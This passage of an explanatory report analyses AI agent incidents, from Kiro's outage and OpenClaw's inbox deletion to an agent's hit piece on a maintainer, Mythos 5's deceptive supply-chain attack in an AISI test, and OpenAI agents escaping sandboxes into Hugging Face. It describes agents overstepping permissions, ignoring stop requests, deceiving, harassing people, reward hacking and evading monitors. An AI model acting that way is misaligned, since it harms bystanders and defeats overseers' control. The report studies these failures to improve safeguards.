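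TV4's explanation changed as the story spread. It first said it knew nothing about an AI agent, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no "independently acting" agent was involved. At about 3 p.m., TV4 announced that its investigation had found the cause to be "the human factor" at Mastiff, "and not AI". Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. TV4's own news department had initially repeated the AI story, according to Observator News' Romanian-language report *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*.

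Neither explanation is well supported. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and nobody has explained publicly what the agent was supposed to do on the server. TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that Lindqvist denied an agent's independent role before the investigation, while also saying that it was unclear what had happened. "The human factor" could mean that somebody deleted the files by hand or that somebody gave a program too much access. The loss during ordinary production work is confirmed, but the agent's involvement is disputed. TV4 acknowledges that the backup failed, which would have been a serious problem in either case.

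The outages of November 2026 are a clearer warning, because technical findings arrived within days. Microsoft 365, a package of email and office services, failed worldwide on 12 November. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide the next day, and transactions at JPMorgan Chase were delayed on 16 November. Viral posts warned of a cyberattack or a national internet shutdown, and some people suspected AI. According to IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'*, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on an unnamed industry contact's suggestion that AI tools might have overwhelmed older systems. Agents can cause such overloads, but investigators found other causes.

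IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) gives the preliminary findings. Microsoft's gateway servers, which pass requests on to its services, had contained an undetected software defect since July. On 12 November, a routine switch of Teams traffic increased their load while about 14% of the capacity was already out of use for another reason. As some servers stopped responding, the system redirected their traffic to the others, which then failed too. At the worst point, more than 80% were unresponsive. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, also went down, but Microsoft said that AI agents played no part in causing the outage.

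The FAA found that its old telecommunications equipment became unstable after receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. It linked the problem to two sites, including one in Arkansas where a contractor had been installing a new router. FAA head Bryan Bedford reported "zero evidence of anything AI-related", although investigators had not yet established the root cause. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, not all of them because of the FAA's order. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for its own outage. PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment* describes the three failures as unrelated.

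A more cautious argument links AI to the outages indirectly. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) summarises the Guardian's report that AI models are finding security flaws faster than companies can safely fix them, which makes accidents during maintenance more likely. This is plausible, and the US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, also said organisations were patching and upgrading at the same time. It may explain why companies are making so many changes, but it doesn't show that an agent made any of the changes behind these three outages.

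### A test of causation

"AI caused the outage" and "user error caused the outage" sound like rival claims, but an outage can have several causes at once. Four questions help to separate them:

1. **Did the agent choose the action?** If an engineer ordered a specific deletion and the agent merely carried it out, the decision was the engineer's. If the engineer asked for a repair and the agent settled on deletion, the agent's choice is part of the cause.
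2. **Would the same permission have let a person do it?** If so, the access settings were also at fault. This does not clear the agent, since a permission makes an action possible without making anybody take it.
3. **Would a person have been likely to do it?** This compares the agent with the realistic alternative, an engineer doing the same job with the same access.
4. **Which safeguard was missing?** The answer shows what to fix, even if the other questions stay open.

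These questions are about causes, and legal liability may be assigned differently. If the answer to the first is no, the agent did not choose the change that caused the outage, but AI may still have contributed through code or advice, as it did in one of Amazon's retail incidents.

In the AWS outage, Kiro probably did choose to delete the environment. The newspaper's sources said so, and Amazon has disputed the blame without giving a different account of who made that choice. A record of the engineers' request and Kiro's tool calls would show whether it did.

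Amazon is right about the second question. Anyone using the misconfigured role could have deleted the environment, so the access settings were a cause of the outage, and narrower access might have prevented it.

The main disagreement is over the third question. Gizmodo replied to Amazon that a person could have made the same error but didn't. That is true, but one outage cannot show how the risks compare. An experienced engineer would probably hesitate to delete a live service to repair it, because customers would lose access during the rebuild. Starting again from nothing is often sensible in a test environment, and an agent that treats live and test environments alike will sometimes choose badly. Still, engineers also make destructive mistakes. If, for example, engineers deleted a live environment once in 10,000 repairs and Kiro did so once in 1,000, using Kiro would make such an outage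 ten times as likely, even with the same misconfigured role. Kiro's involvement would then not be a coincidence. Amazon has published no such figures.

On the fourth question, the missing safeguards were a properly limited role and a review that the agent could not bypass. Amazon's decision to make peer review mandatory suggests it reached a similar conclusion. TechTarget also takes the outage as a sign that Amazon staff using Kiro had not always reviewed its output.

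On the available evidence, Kiro's choice and the misconfigured role probably both caused the outage. "User error" accurately describes how the agent got permission to delete the environment, but it does not explain why the agent did so. Amazon reviews its outages internally through its Correction of Error process, so it may already have the records needed to explain the agent's choice.

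## Why users often cannot see, stop or undo what an agent does

After the Kiro outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory, which relies on a person catching a bad action before it takes effect. When an agent fails, its user needs to know what it can do, see what it is doing, stop it, and undo what it has done. Each of these gets harder as the user delegates more work at once.

The clinic manager who reviews every action before it runs can see a request to move a patient to Monday and reject it, so there is nothing to undo. If the manager tires of this and lets the agent run until it finishes, the manager has to work out beforehand everything the agent could do with its tools and credentials. Crane, for example, did not know that his token could delete a volume. The agent also works in the background, so the manager sees only a summary. The Claude Cowork user who lost family photographs could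 not see which files the agent was removing while it tidied the desktop.

A user can stop an agent only if they are looking at the right moment and have a control that works. Whether they can undo its work depends on what is left afterwards. For example, Google's Antigravity ran a delete command that bypassed the recycle bin, so the user could not restore the files from there.

Wang and colleagues argue for looking at an agent's settings as well as its model. They give most weight to how much the agent completes between points where a human is involved, whether one of those points comes before the risky step, and whether anyone can reverse the result.

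An agent's settings clearly matter for whether users can undo its actions, since even a much better model cannot unsend an email. How much the settings matter overall is less certain, because a better model also makes fewer mistakes. The argument for their importance rests on published incidents, which differ in model, task and settings, and the cases involving more autonomous agents are mostly recent. Wang and colleagues propose a better test, which keeps the model and task fixed, changes only the settings, and records whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone the failure.

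### The Operator purchase

In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, was trying out Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites on a person's behalf. He asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address and the logins it needed to search grocery delivery services. Operator then bought a dozen eggs through one of them, Instacart. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* lists the charge as $31.43.

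OpenAI had said in its launch announcement, which Futurism quotes, that Operator "should ask for approval" before submitting an order. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake, and that the company was examining why it "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The purchase happened during ordinary use, and OpenAI confirmed it.

The logins that let Operator compare prices also let it buy. Wang and colleagues point out that the same request would have produced a list if Operator had only been able to report what it found. OpenAI's explanation also suggests that the confirmation step depended at least partly on the model generating a request for confirmation. If Fowler's bank had required him to approve the payment on his phone, the order would have waited for his approval whatever the model did.

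According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, OpenAI has since said that ChatGPT's agent mode asks permission before a purchase and that the user can interrupt it at any time. The promise to ask permission is much the same as the earlier one, and being able to interrupt the agent helps only users who are watching it.

### The OpenClaw inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and can direct through a chat app. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using it to sort her email. After the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, she asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

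The agent began clearing the inbox anyway. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced her screenshot of the conversation. It shows a command labelled "Nuclear option" to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Another command had the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and shut down all its processes.

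Wang and colleagues say that the agent had by then irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, but Yue could perhaps have recovered most of them. In an apology quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent wrote that it had "bulk-trashed and archived" hundreds of emails. Archiving an email does not delete it, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days. The incident happened in ordinary use, and the evidence for it is Yue's posts and screenshots.

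OpenClaw did have a stop command. PC Gamer reports a reply telling Yue that sending "stop" by itself would have ended the run, and Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* also mentions that the word is hard-coded. But every message in her screenshot that contained "stop" also included other words. According to release notes from OpenClaw (2026), a version numbered 24 February, the day after her post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that end a run, and these match two of her messages. The phrase must still be the whole message, and the examples in the notes do not include "Stop don't do anything".

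If the program does not recognise a message as a stop command, it handles the message as ordinary chat. Documentation that OpenClaw published later in 2026 describes several settings for messages that arrive while the agent is working. Some hold the message until the run has ended, which is too late to prevent a deletion. Another passes the message to the model once the tools already running have finished, but the model can still produce another delete command after receiving it.

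It is unclear which of these happened to Yue. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a machine-generated entry in its incident monitor, says that the agent "ignored her commands", which assumes that the model had received them.

A separate stop button avoids much of this problem. In Replit's *Message Queue*, follow-up messages wait until the agent finishes its current turn, but a Stop control interrupts the turn, so the user doesn't have to guess which words will stop the agent. Even a working stop button only prevents further actions. Wang and colleagues describe an Australian telecoms company whose software reportedly kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. This also happened during ordinary use. Stopping the software could not bring back technicians who had already left.

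### How a long session loses an instruction

Yue blamed the deletion on compaction, a process that shortens an agent's history. A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The harness sends the history back to the model at every step, so each email the agent reads uses up more of the window.

When the context window is nearly full, the harness replaces the older part of the history with a summary. OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains that recent messages stay intact. The technique is common, and the British government's AI Security Institute uses a version in its own testing software. The institute's *Compaction* says that this version starts by default when the window is 90% full.

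Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens and each email takes up 600. A test inbox of 50 emails uses 30,000 tokens, so the harness doesn't shorten anything. In a real inbox, the agent reaches the 90% mark after 300 emails. Yue's instruction came before nearly all of them, so the harness summarises it but keeps the latest emails word for word.

The summary might accurately record that the user wants to clean up her inbox and that the agent has found 140 emails to delete, but omit the condition that the agent must wait. From then on, the model's input contains a task and a list of emails to delete, with no rule against deleting them. The program has not crashed and shows no error. OpenClaw's control panel marks where compaction happened and shows how many tokens it saved, but Yue could not tell from this that her instruction was missing.

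Her explanation fits what happened, particularly the weeks of success on a small inbox, but it isn't proven. She had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she may have missed something and calls this "the part I haven't figured out yet".

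When she asked whether it remembered her rule, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This seems to contradict her, but the reply is no better as evidence than the PocketOS confession, because her question had just repeated the rule. OpenClaw saves each summary in the session's transcript, so reading the transcript would show whether the summary kept the rule.

One remedy is to put rules in a memory file, which survives compaction, according to Tom's Hardware. The UK institute's software can also warn the model to save its notes before compaction. After the deletion, Yue's agent wrote her rule into its memory file and promised not to do it again. The file makes the rule less likely to disappear, but the agent can still fail to follow it. A credential that let the agent read emails but not move or delete them would have kept working however often the harness shortened the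 history. Yue would then have had to delete the emails herself or grant wider access after approving the list.

### How far an agent gets between looks

Yue noticed the problem while it was happening, but many users check on an agent only now and then. Suppose an agent acts every 3 seconds and its user checks every 5 minutes. If a fault occurs at a random moment, the next check comes 150 seconds later on average, after the agent has taken about 50 more actions. If the fault occurs just after a check, the agent can take up to 100.

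If the user looks every *T* seconds and the agent acts every *a* seconds, then from a random moment the agent takes an average of *T*/(2*a*) actions before the user next looks. That number halves if the user looks twice as often and doubles if the agent works twice as fast.

The calculation assumes that the user checks at regular intervals and spots the fault at the first check after it occurs. If the gaps between checks alternate between 1 minute and 9 minutes, the average gap is still 5 minutes, but a random fault is nine times as likely to fall in a long gap, so the average wait rises to 246 seconds, or 82 actions. If the gaps are a regular 5 minutes but the user has only a 50% chance of spotting the fault at each check, the user needs one extra check on average, and the average wait rises to 450 seconds, or 150 actions.

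Most unattended work is much shorter than this. Anthropic found that the median stretch in Claude Code lasts 45 seconds. At one action every 3 seconds, a fault at a random point in that stretch would be followed by only 7 or 8 actions on average. But a customer quoted in Anthropic's marketing page *Running auto mode in production* left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. At the same rate, a fault at a random point in that night would be followed by 4,200 actions on average.

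Not all of those actions do damage. An agent that has saved one file in the wrong folder may do the rest of its work correctly. But later actions can make a mistake worse because the agent builds on it, as the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). The PocketOS agent, however, needed only one request to delete the database, so even a user who looked every 10 seconds would probably have been too late.

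### Whether people read approval prompts

An approval prompt lets the user stop an action before it happens, because the agent cannot act until the user answers. Its value depends on whether the user reads it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with 93% in Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The newer article also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and that 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer.

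If 97% of proposed commands are harmless, a user who reads each one closely will also approve 97%, so an approval rate that high does not prove carelessness. A better measure of care is the share of dangerous commands that users reject.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid testers who were doing coding work in a practice environment. Once in each session, it replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

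Auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands and let the other 110 through.

These results are striking, but Anthropic was promoting auto mode at the time and made it the default on several plans a week later. The testers also had little to lose and might have read more carefully if the command had threatened their own work, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Even if people actually caught dangerous commands three times as often, they would still miss more than half of them.

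Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

In the earlier article's test, automated checking missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Given the testers' results, that review has to involve more than answering the usual prompts.

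Users reject more of an agent's proposals when there is more to think about. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections are probably about style or cost rather than danger, but they suggest that users read the plans. Even after a user approves a plan, the agent may depart from it or carry out an approved step on the wrong files.

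An approval step can also fail before anyone sees a request. Operator did not ask for approval, and Wang and colleagues say that Kiro's inherited permissions let it bypass the two-person check.

### Asking only about irreversible actions

One solution is to interrupt the user only for irreversible actions. An agent that acts every 3 seconds takes 1,200 actions an hour. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents take are irreversible. At that rate, the user would get about 10 prompts an hour instead of 1,200. The user could spend longer on each one, and mistakes in the other actions could be repaired afterwards.

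Even early in a session, the testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands, so reducing the number of prompts would not be enough by itself. Each prompt would also have to show what the action will destroy, which the agent left out of its announcement to Grigorev.

Someone also has to recognise an irreversible action before it happens, which is a harder problem. If the agent decides when to ask, the false belief that causes a mistake can also stop it from asking. If the PocketOS agent really thought the volume was part of staging, it might not have asked. Anthropic's log of internal incidents contains similar errors. In one, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

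The designer can list the commands that need approval instead of letting the agent decide when to ask. But the harm a command can do depends on where it runs. Deleting a file from a Dropbox folder is usually reversible, while deleting it from a disk without a backup may not be. A list also misses deletions made through a general-purpose tool, as happened at PocketOS.

Requiring approval whenever there is doubt brings back many of the interruptions. Anthropic's checker has a fast first stage that leans towards blocking. On its own, this stage missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases and blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The full checker missed 17% of the real cases but blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. At 1,200 harmless actions an hour, the first stage alone would cause about 102 needless interruptions, and the full checker about 5.

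Designers can make the choice less important by making more actions reversible. An agent can move emails to the trash instead of erasing them, or fill a shopping basket and leave the order to the user. It can also hold outgoing messages. The delay has to be at least as long as the time between the user's checks, so an agent that works overnight would have to hold its messages until morning.

Some actions cannot wait that long. If the clinic's agent has to tell a patient that an appointment an hour away is cancelled, a message held until the evening is useless. The manager has to approve the message promptly or accept the risk of letting the agent send it without approval.

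## Harm to people who never used the agent

Approval prompts, stop buttons and delays are controls for the agent's user. If the clinic's agent emails the wrong patient, that patient cannot stop the run or change the agent's instructions, and may not know that an agent wrote the email. Wang and colleagues found that some of the more autonomous incidents they studied harmed people who had never used the agent.

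An agent can harm someone who never used it because that person is in the way of its goal. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mentions an Australian whose agent was supposed to book an early-morning gym class. The agent reportedly got into the gym's system and removed somebody else's booking to make room, which its user had not intended. The story comes from ordinary use but is second-hand and unconfirmed. If it's true, the agent's goal covered only the user and included no reason to avoid taking a stranger's place.

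A person can also have something the agent needs, such as information or the power to approve a request. Agents look for these in places that people built for each other, like comment threads, tip lines and support inboxes. These places work partly because writing a message takes effort and the sender usually has a reputation to lose, but an agent can post continuously and has no reputation to protect.

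### The attack on a software maintainer

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Volunteers maintain it. In February 2026, an account calling itself MJ Rathbun, run by an OpenClaw agent, proposed a change meant to make the library slightly faster. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that rejecting it was routine. The project requires a human who understands the code to vouch for each contribution, because AI-written submissions were already straining reviewers.

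Another reason to refuse was that Shambaugh had reserved the task for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to make the change himself. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have accepted the code from anybody.

Willison (2026) noted on 12 February that the agent replied to Scott Shambaugh with a link to a blog post about him. The post, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", was about 1,100 words long. It accused him of prejudice and claimed that he had rejected the code because an AI threatened his sense of his own value. The agent used his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, searched the internet for personal information about him, and presented invented details as fact. It later apologised, but left the post online and kept submitting code to other projects.

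Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a reply. He estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally when people had a direct link to its post and had not read his version. His estimate is an impression, not a count, but it suggests that the post did some damage. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh, and withdrew the article. Shambaugh also worries that an employer's AI system might one day find the post and report that he is prejudiced, though he has no evidence that this has happened.

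Shambaugh was better prepared than most people would be. He already knew how these agents worked, so he did not mistake the post for the work of an obsessive stranger who might hurt him. He had also removed his personal information from data brokers. Someone who had never heard of OpenClaw might reasonably have been frightened.

### What the agent chose and what its instructions encouraged

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and apologised, according to The Decoder. In the statement Shambaugh published, the operator calls the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. But the agent was working with the maintainers of real projects, so the case belongs under ordinary use.

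The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, blog frequently about its work and manage its own schedule. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent also had a personality file that described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, call things out, push back and not "stand down". The file's one firm rule was not to be obnoxious or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, and the operator does not know when some of the more combative lines appeared.

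These instructions made a rude reply likely and gave the agent somewhere to publish it. But they did not mention Shambaugh, or direct the agent to research his past or answer a rejection with a public attack. If the operator's account is true, the agent chose whom to target, what to accuse him of and when to publish.

The operator has an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody can verify the statement. One sentence in it reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence is the account's activity record, which shows 59 hours of continuous work, with the post appearing eight hours in. This makes a human impostor unlikely, but it is weaker evidence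 against an operator who sent one angry message, since a single message would not interrupt the pattern.

404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* is also cautious, calling Rathbun an "alleged" agent and noting that people had been posing as AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for such agents. The post is confirmed, but it is disputed whether the agent acted independently.

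Even on the most favourable version of events, the operator could have taken the post down, but instead told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six days. The operator did not spend the few minutes it would have taken to read each post before publication, and Shambaugh bore the consequences.

### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has much better records of a similar case because it was running the agents itself. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

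In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The five other models took none in their combined 44 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It then posed as several users who told the maintainer they wanted the code accepted. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, warned the maintainer. The agent used another false account to try to discredit Demir, but the maintainer refused the code.

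AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and no malicious code reached the project's users, which would have been a serious harm. But the agent deceived a volunteer, and a fake person publicly attacked the credibility of a student who had spotted the danger. Both were real harms, though small. AISI admits that the margin between success and failure was narrow in several cases, and that human vigilance made the difference.

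AISI's monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI and Anthropic both confirm what happened. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had not forbidden deception because it had not thought this necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible unless the agent went outside its limits. The faulty prompt cannot be the full explanation, since agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

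### Whether it helps to say that the target is real

In a follow-up investigation published on 23 October, AISI (2026) tested whether the agent attacked a real maintainer because it took the person for part of the simulated network. AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of the work so far, edited to say that the target was a real human with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the rate of attacks did not fall. When researchers asked whether going ahead would be harmful, the model often agreed that it would, and then went ahead.

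The warning did not protect the maintainer. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded that the target was simulated after all, but it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model favoured whichever conclusion let it continue the task. The model may instead have treated the statement about a real person as part of the exercise, since hacking exercises often contain false information.

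Anthropic published its own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the same day. It restarted the agent from one point in the original transcript and counted how often the attack followed. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, the attack followed 83% of the time with Mythos 5 and between 0 and 13% of the time with three other models.

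The 83% comes from replays that began partway through a run that had ended in an attack, so it does not show how often Mythos 5 attacks strangers in hacking tests generally. Only 21% of its complete runs involved any unsanctioned action. The comparison between models is more informative because all four started from the same situation. The large gap between them suggests that the choice of model can matter a great deal, even though none of them could have contacted the maintainer without internet access. This result is a reason not to attribute too much to settings, which Wang and colleagues emphasize most.

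Anthropic also found that the model was hard to steer away from the attack once it had begun. Its newer models are less likely to behave this way, according to the company's own assessment.

### A false police tip and an invented policy

On 18 July 2026, a week before the trouble in AISI's test began, another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in a Philadelphia police web form that asks the public for information about unsolved murders. The model indicated that it might have information about a real case. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), its job was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. Submitting a tip is an obvious example task for a page with a tip form.

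The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. This happened in a test or training run rather than in ordinary use. The account comes from Anthropic, which disclosed the event in October and said it was changing its training. The event counts as a hazard because it caused no known harm. If the tip had got through, a detective might have wasted time on it, and a victim's family might have heard there was a new lead.

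In April 2025, some Cursor customers wrote to the company's support agent without knowing it was an AI system. The program was logging them out when they moved between computers, and they asked why. The agent, replying by email as "Sam", told them that a new policy limited each subscription to one device, but no such policy existed. Several customers said publicly that they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, confirmed the mistake and apologised, and Cursor began labelling AI-written support emails.

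This happened in ordinary use. Sam only wrote emails, so it was closer to a chatbot than the other agents here were, but customers believed it because they took it for an employee who knew the rules. Labeling Sam as an AI would have given them a reason to check. A label would have helped Shambaugh less, because he knew from the start that he was dealing with an agent.

### How a victim could find the owner

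Sam's customers could complain to Cursor, but Shambaugh could only publish an appeal asking the agent's owner to contact him. Setting up an OpenClaw agent requires no registration, and the account it posts from doesn't have to show its owner's name.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the evidence is split between the victim and the company whose model the agent runs on. The victim sees what the agent did but doesn't know which company's model it uses. That company can link each model call to a customer's account through its logs, but does not know what the agent did with the output. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, each company investigated its own half of the event until the two inquiries connected. Investigators can combine such evidence by hand, but each case takes time and the co-operation of several organisations.

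Chocron and colleagues propose a shortcut:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a website's abuse team, places a distinctive piece of text where the agent will read it. Their example is a reference code like RMA-7T4Q19.
2. The agent's software sends the text to the AI company as part of the model's input.
3. The body gives the company the code and a short period in which the agent read it.
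4. The company searches its logs for that period and finds the account.

A random code of six letters or digits has about 2.2 billion possible values, so an accidental match within a few minutes of logs is very unlikely. In tests, this method found the right session almost every time when the owner was not trying to hide.

This method might have worked on MJ Rathbun. The agent regularly checked GitHub for comments that mentioned it, so GitHub could have put a code in one. The operator was switching between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything the agent did. GitHub might therefore have had to ask each company to look for the code, though one match would have been enough.

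### Privacy and owners who do not co-operate

The method requires AI companies to keep records of what their customers' agents read, linked to the customers' accounts. Each search also covers the records of people who have done nothing wrong. A government could use the same technique to unmask a journalist whose agent was reading its websites. Chocron and colleagues propose that companies accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit how many they accept, log them for audit, and keep each one secret from the agent's owner. Secrecy protects an investigation, but it may also prevent an innocent owner from ever learning of the search and objecting to it.

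An owner who wants to hide can run a program that rewrites incoming text and removes any odd codes. For these cases, the proposal uses features that the agent needs for its work, such as the topic and tone of a phone call, so removing them also makes the agent worse at its job. But such features are less distinctive than a code. Suppose investigators plant five, each of which turns up by chance in 1% of sessions, independently of the others. Among a million innocent sessions, a search for all five would almost certainly match none. If the company accepted any three of the five, to allow for some rewriting, the search would match about ten, and someone would have to investigate those innocent customers.

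The method does not cover owners who run a model on their own hardware, because no outside company has the logs. Chocron and colleagues argue that most capable agents, including those many criminals use, still depend on hosted models. Shambaugh is less reassured because open models that run on personal computers are already widespread and improving.

Shambaugh wants laws that require agents to identify themselves, make their owners traceable and liable, and oblige websites to enforce these rules. Such a law would give victims somewhere to complain without anyone's logs having to be searched. It would also reveal who owns harmless agents, in communities where many human contributors use pseudonyms. Owners who intend to harass people would probably ignore it. Shambaugh found clues to the location of Rathbun's operator but did not publish them, because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

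A website can sometimes stop an agent by closing its account, even without knowing who owns the agent. This is quick and exposes nobody's identity, but the agent may come back under another name. The agent in AISI's test considered doing this when people publicly challenged its code.

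## Agents that entered or altered other organisations' systems

An agent may break into a system to get something useful stored there, even though the system's owner has nothing to do with the agent's task. Most of the known cases happened in tests or training runs, where a program scored the agent's work.

Suppose an agent must exploit a software flaw in a test and return a hidden code as proof. It scores one point for the right code, even if it took the code from a third party's server, and zero otherwise. If the flaw is impossible to exploit, honest work always scores zero, so even a break-in with a 2% chance of finding the code has a higher expected score. This incentive exists even if the agent has no hostility towards the server's owner.

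Developers call this reward hacking, which means earning the score in a way the designers did not intend. Training can reinforce it by making a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In one training run described by OpenAI, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that helped to produce the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

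### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, environments meant to be cut off from the internet, and had switched off its filters against hacking to measure its models' maximum capability. Two models took part: GPT-5.6 Sol and, more heavily, a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never planned to release.

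The agents got past their restrictions by exploiting software flaws and using credentials that strangers had left exposed online. Both companies confirm the intrusion, which unfolded as follows:

- 27 June: A security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Staff traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, which were using an internal software service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
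- 4–7 July: The agents' heavy use knocked the service out. OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator rights over it, rebuilt it with tighter rules, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.
- 8 July: Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.
- 11–13 July: Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems and ran their own commands on 41 servers.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had broken in. It did not know whose.
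- 17 July: OpenAI, which was a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.
- 19–20 July: Another alert led OpenAI to investigate and stop the tests. It found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them. The two companies then realised they were investigating the same event.
- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed its models' role publicly.
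- 26 August: OpenAI published a technical report, and outside investigators published a separate review.

OpenAI first called Hugging Face four days after its agents' last known action there, and nobody at OpenAI had made the connection. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates the call to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's later report does.

The decision of 27 June looks worse because, about a month earlier, other staff had seen an agent using a message board and others accessing the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand what the message board meant. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

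### Why accounts give different start dates

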